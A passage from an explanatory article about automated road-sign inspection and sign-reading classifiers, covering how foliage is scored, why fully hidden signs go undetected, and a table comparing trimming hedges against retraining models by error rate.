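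The system flagged 68 of 462 signs for immediate replacement, all because they reflected too little light and none because of foliage. This is weak evidence that the city's signs were free of leaves, because the study doesn't report how many were overgrown or what share of overgrown signs the system finds. The best model's similarity score of 0.76 for surroundings measures how closely its words matched those of human annotators.

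The scoring also gives foliage little weight. Surroundings contribute at most 1 point out of 10, so an overgrown sign in otherwise perfect condition could score 9, which the system treats as fit for continued use. A very low legibility score would still trigger an alarm, but the system would recommend replacing the sign when only the foliage needs trimming. In one published example, the model rated a stop sign "partially obstructed" under legibility and "unobstructed" under surroundings.

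A sign completely hidden by a hedge would get no score, because the system has to detect a sign before it can score it. An inspection for foliage therefore needs a list of where signs should be, and a rule that someone checks any listed location where the camera finds no sign.

### Trimming the hedge or retraining the classifier

The earlier estimate of errors on the road allows a rough comparison of remedies. It assumed that 3% of signs were partly covered and that the system misread 36% of those, 1% of uncovered signs in clear weather, and 5% of uncovered signs in rain. The table shows how different remedies would change the overall error rate.

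| Remedy | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.53% |
| Trim the foliage from two-thirds of the covered signs | 1.83% |
| Halve errors on covered signs by training, at no cost elsewhere | 1.99% |
| Halve them, but misread 1.3 points more of all other signs | 3.25% |
| Halve errors in rain by training | 2.23% |

The fourth row uses the loss that Saxena and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on uncovered signs. Because 97% of signs in this example are uncovered, even a classifier that read every covered sign correctly wouldn't make up for that loss. Carmakers should therefore insist on training that preserves accuracy on uncovered signs, or use the specially trained classifier only when another model detects that a sign is covered.

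Trimming a hedge that blocks a sign also helps human drivers and older cars, and it reveals detail that no classifier could recover while it was hidden. But hedges grow back and a council has to visit every sign, whereas one software update can reach a whole fleet. Nobody can clear rain or fog from the road, so the practical remedies for those are better training, more video frames and accurate estimates of uncertainty.

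Data from cars could make it cheaper for the council to keep signs clear of foliage. If cars repeatedly miss the same signs, as in the earlier example of a fleet that missed only 20 of 100, the council could start with those 20.
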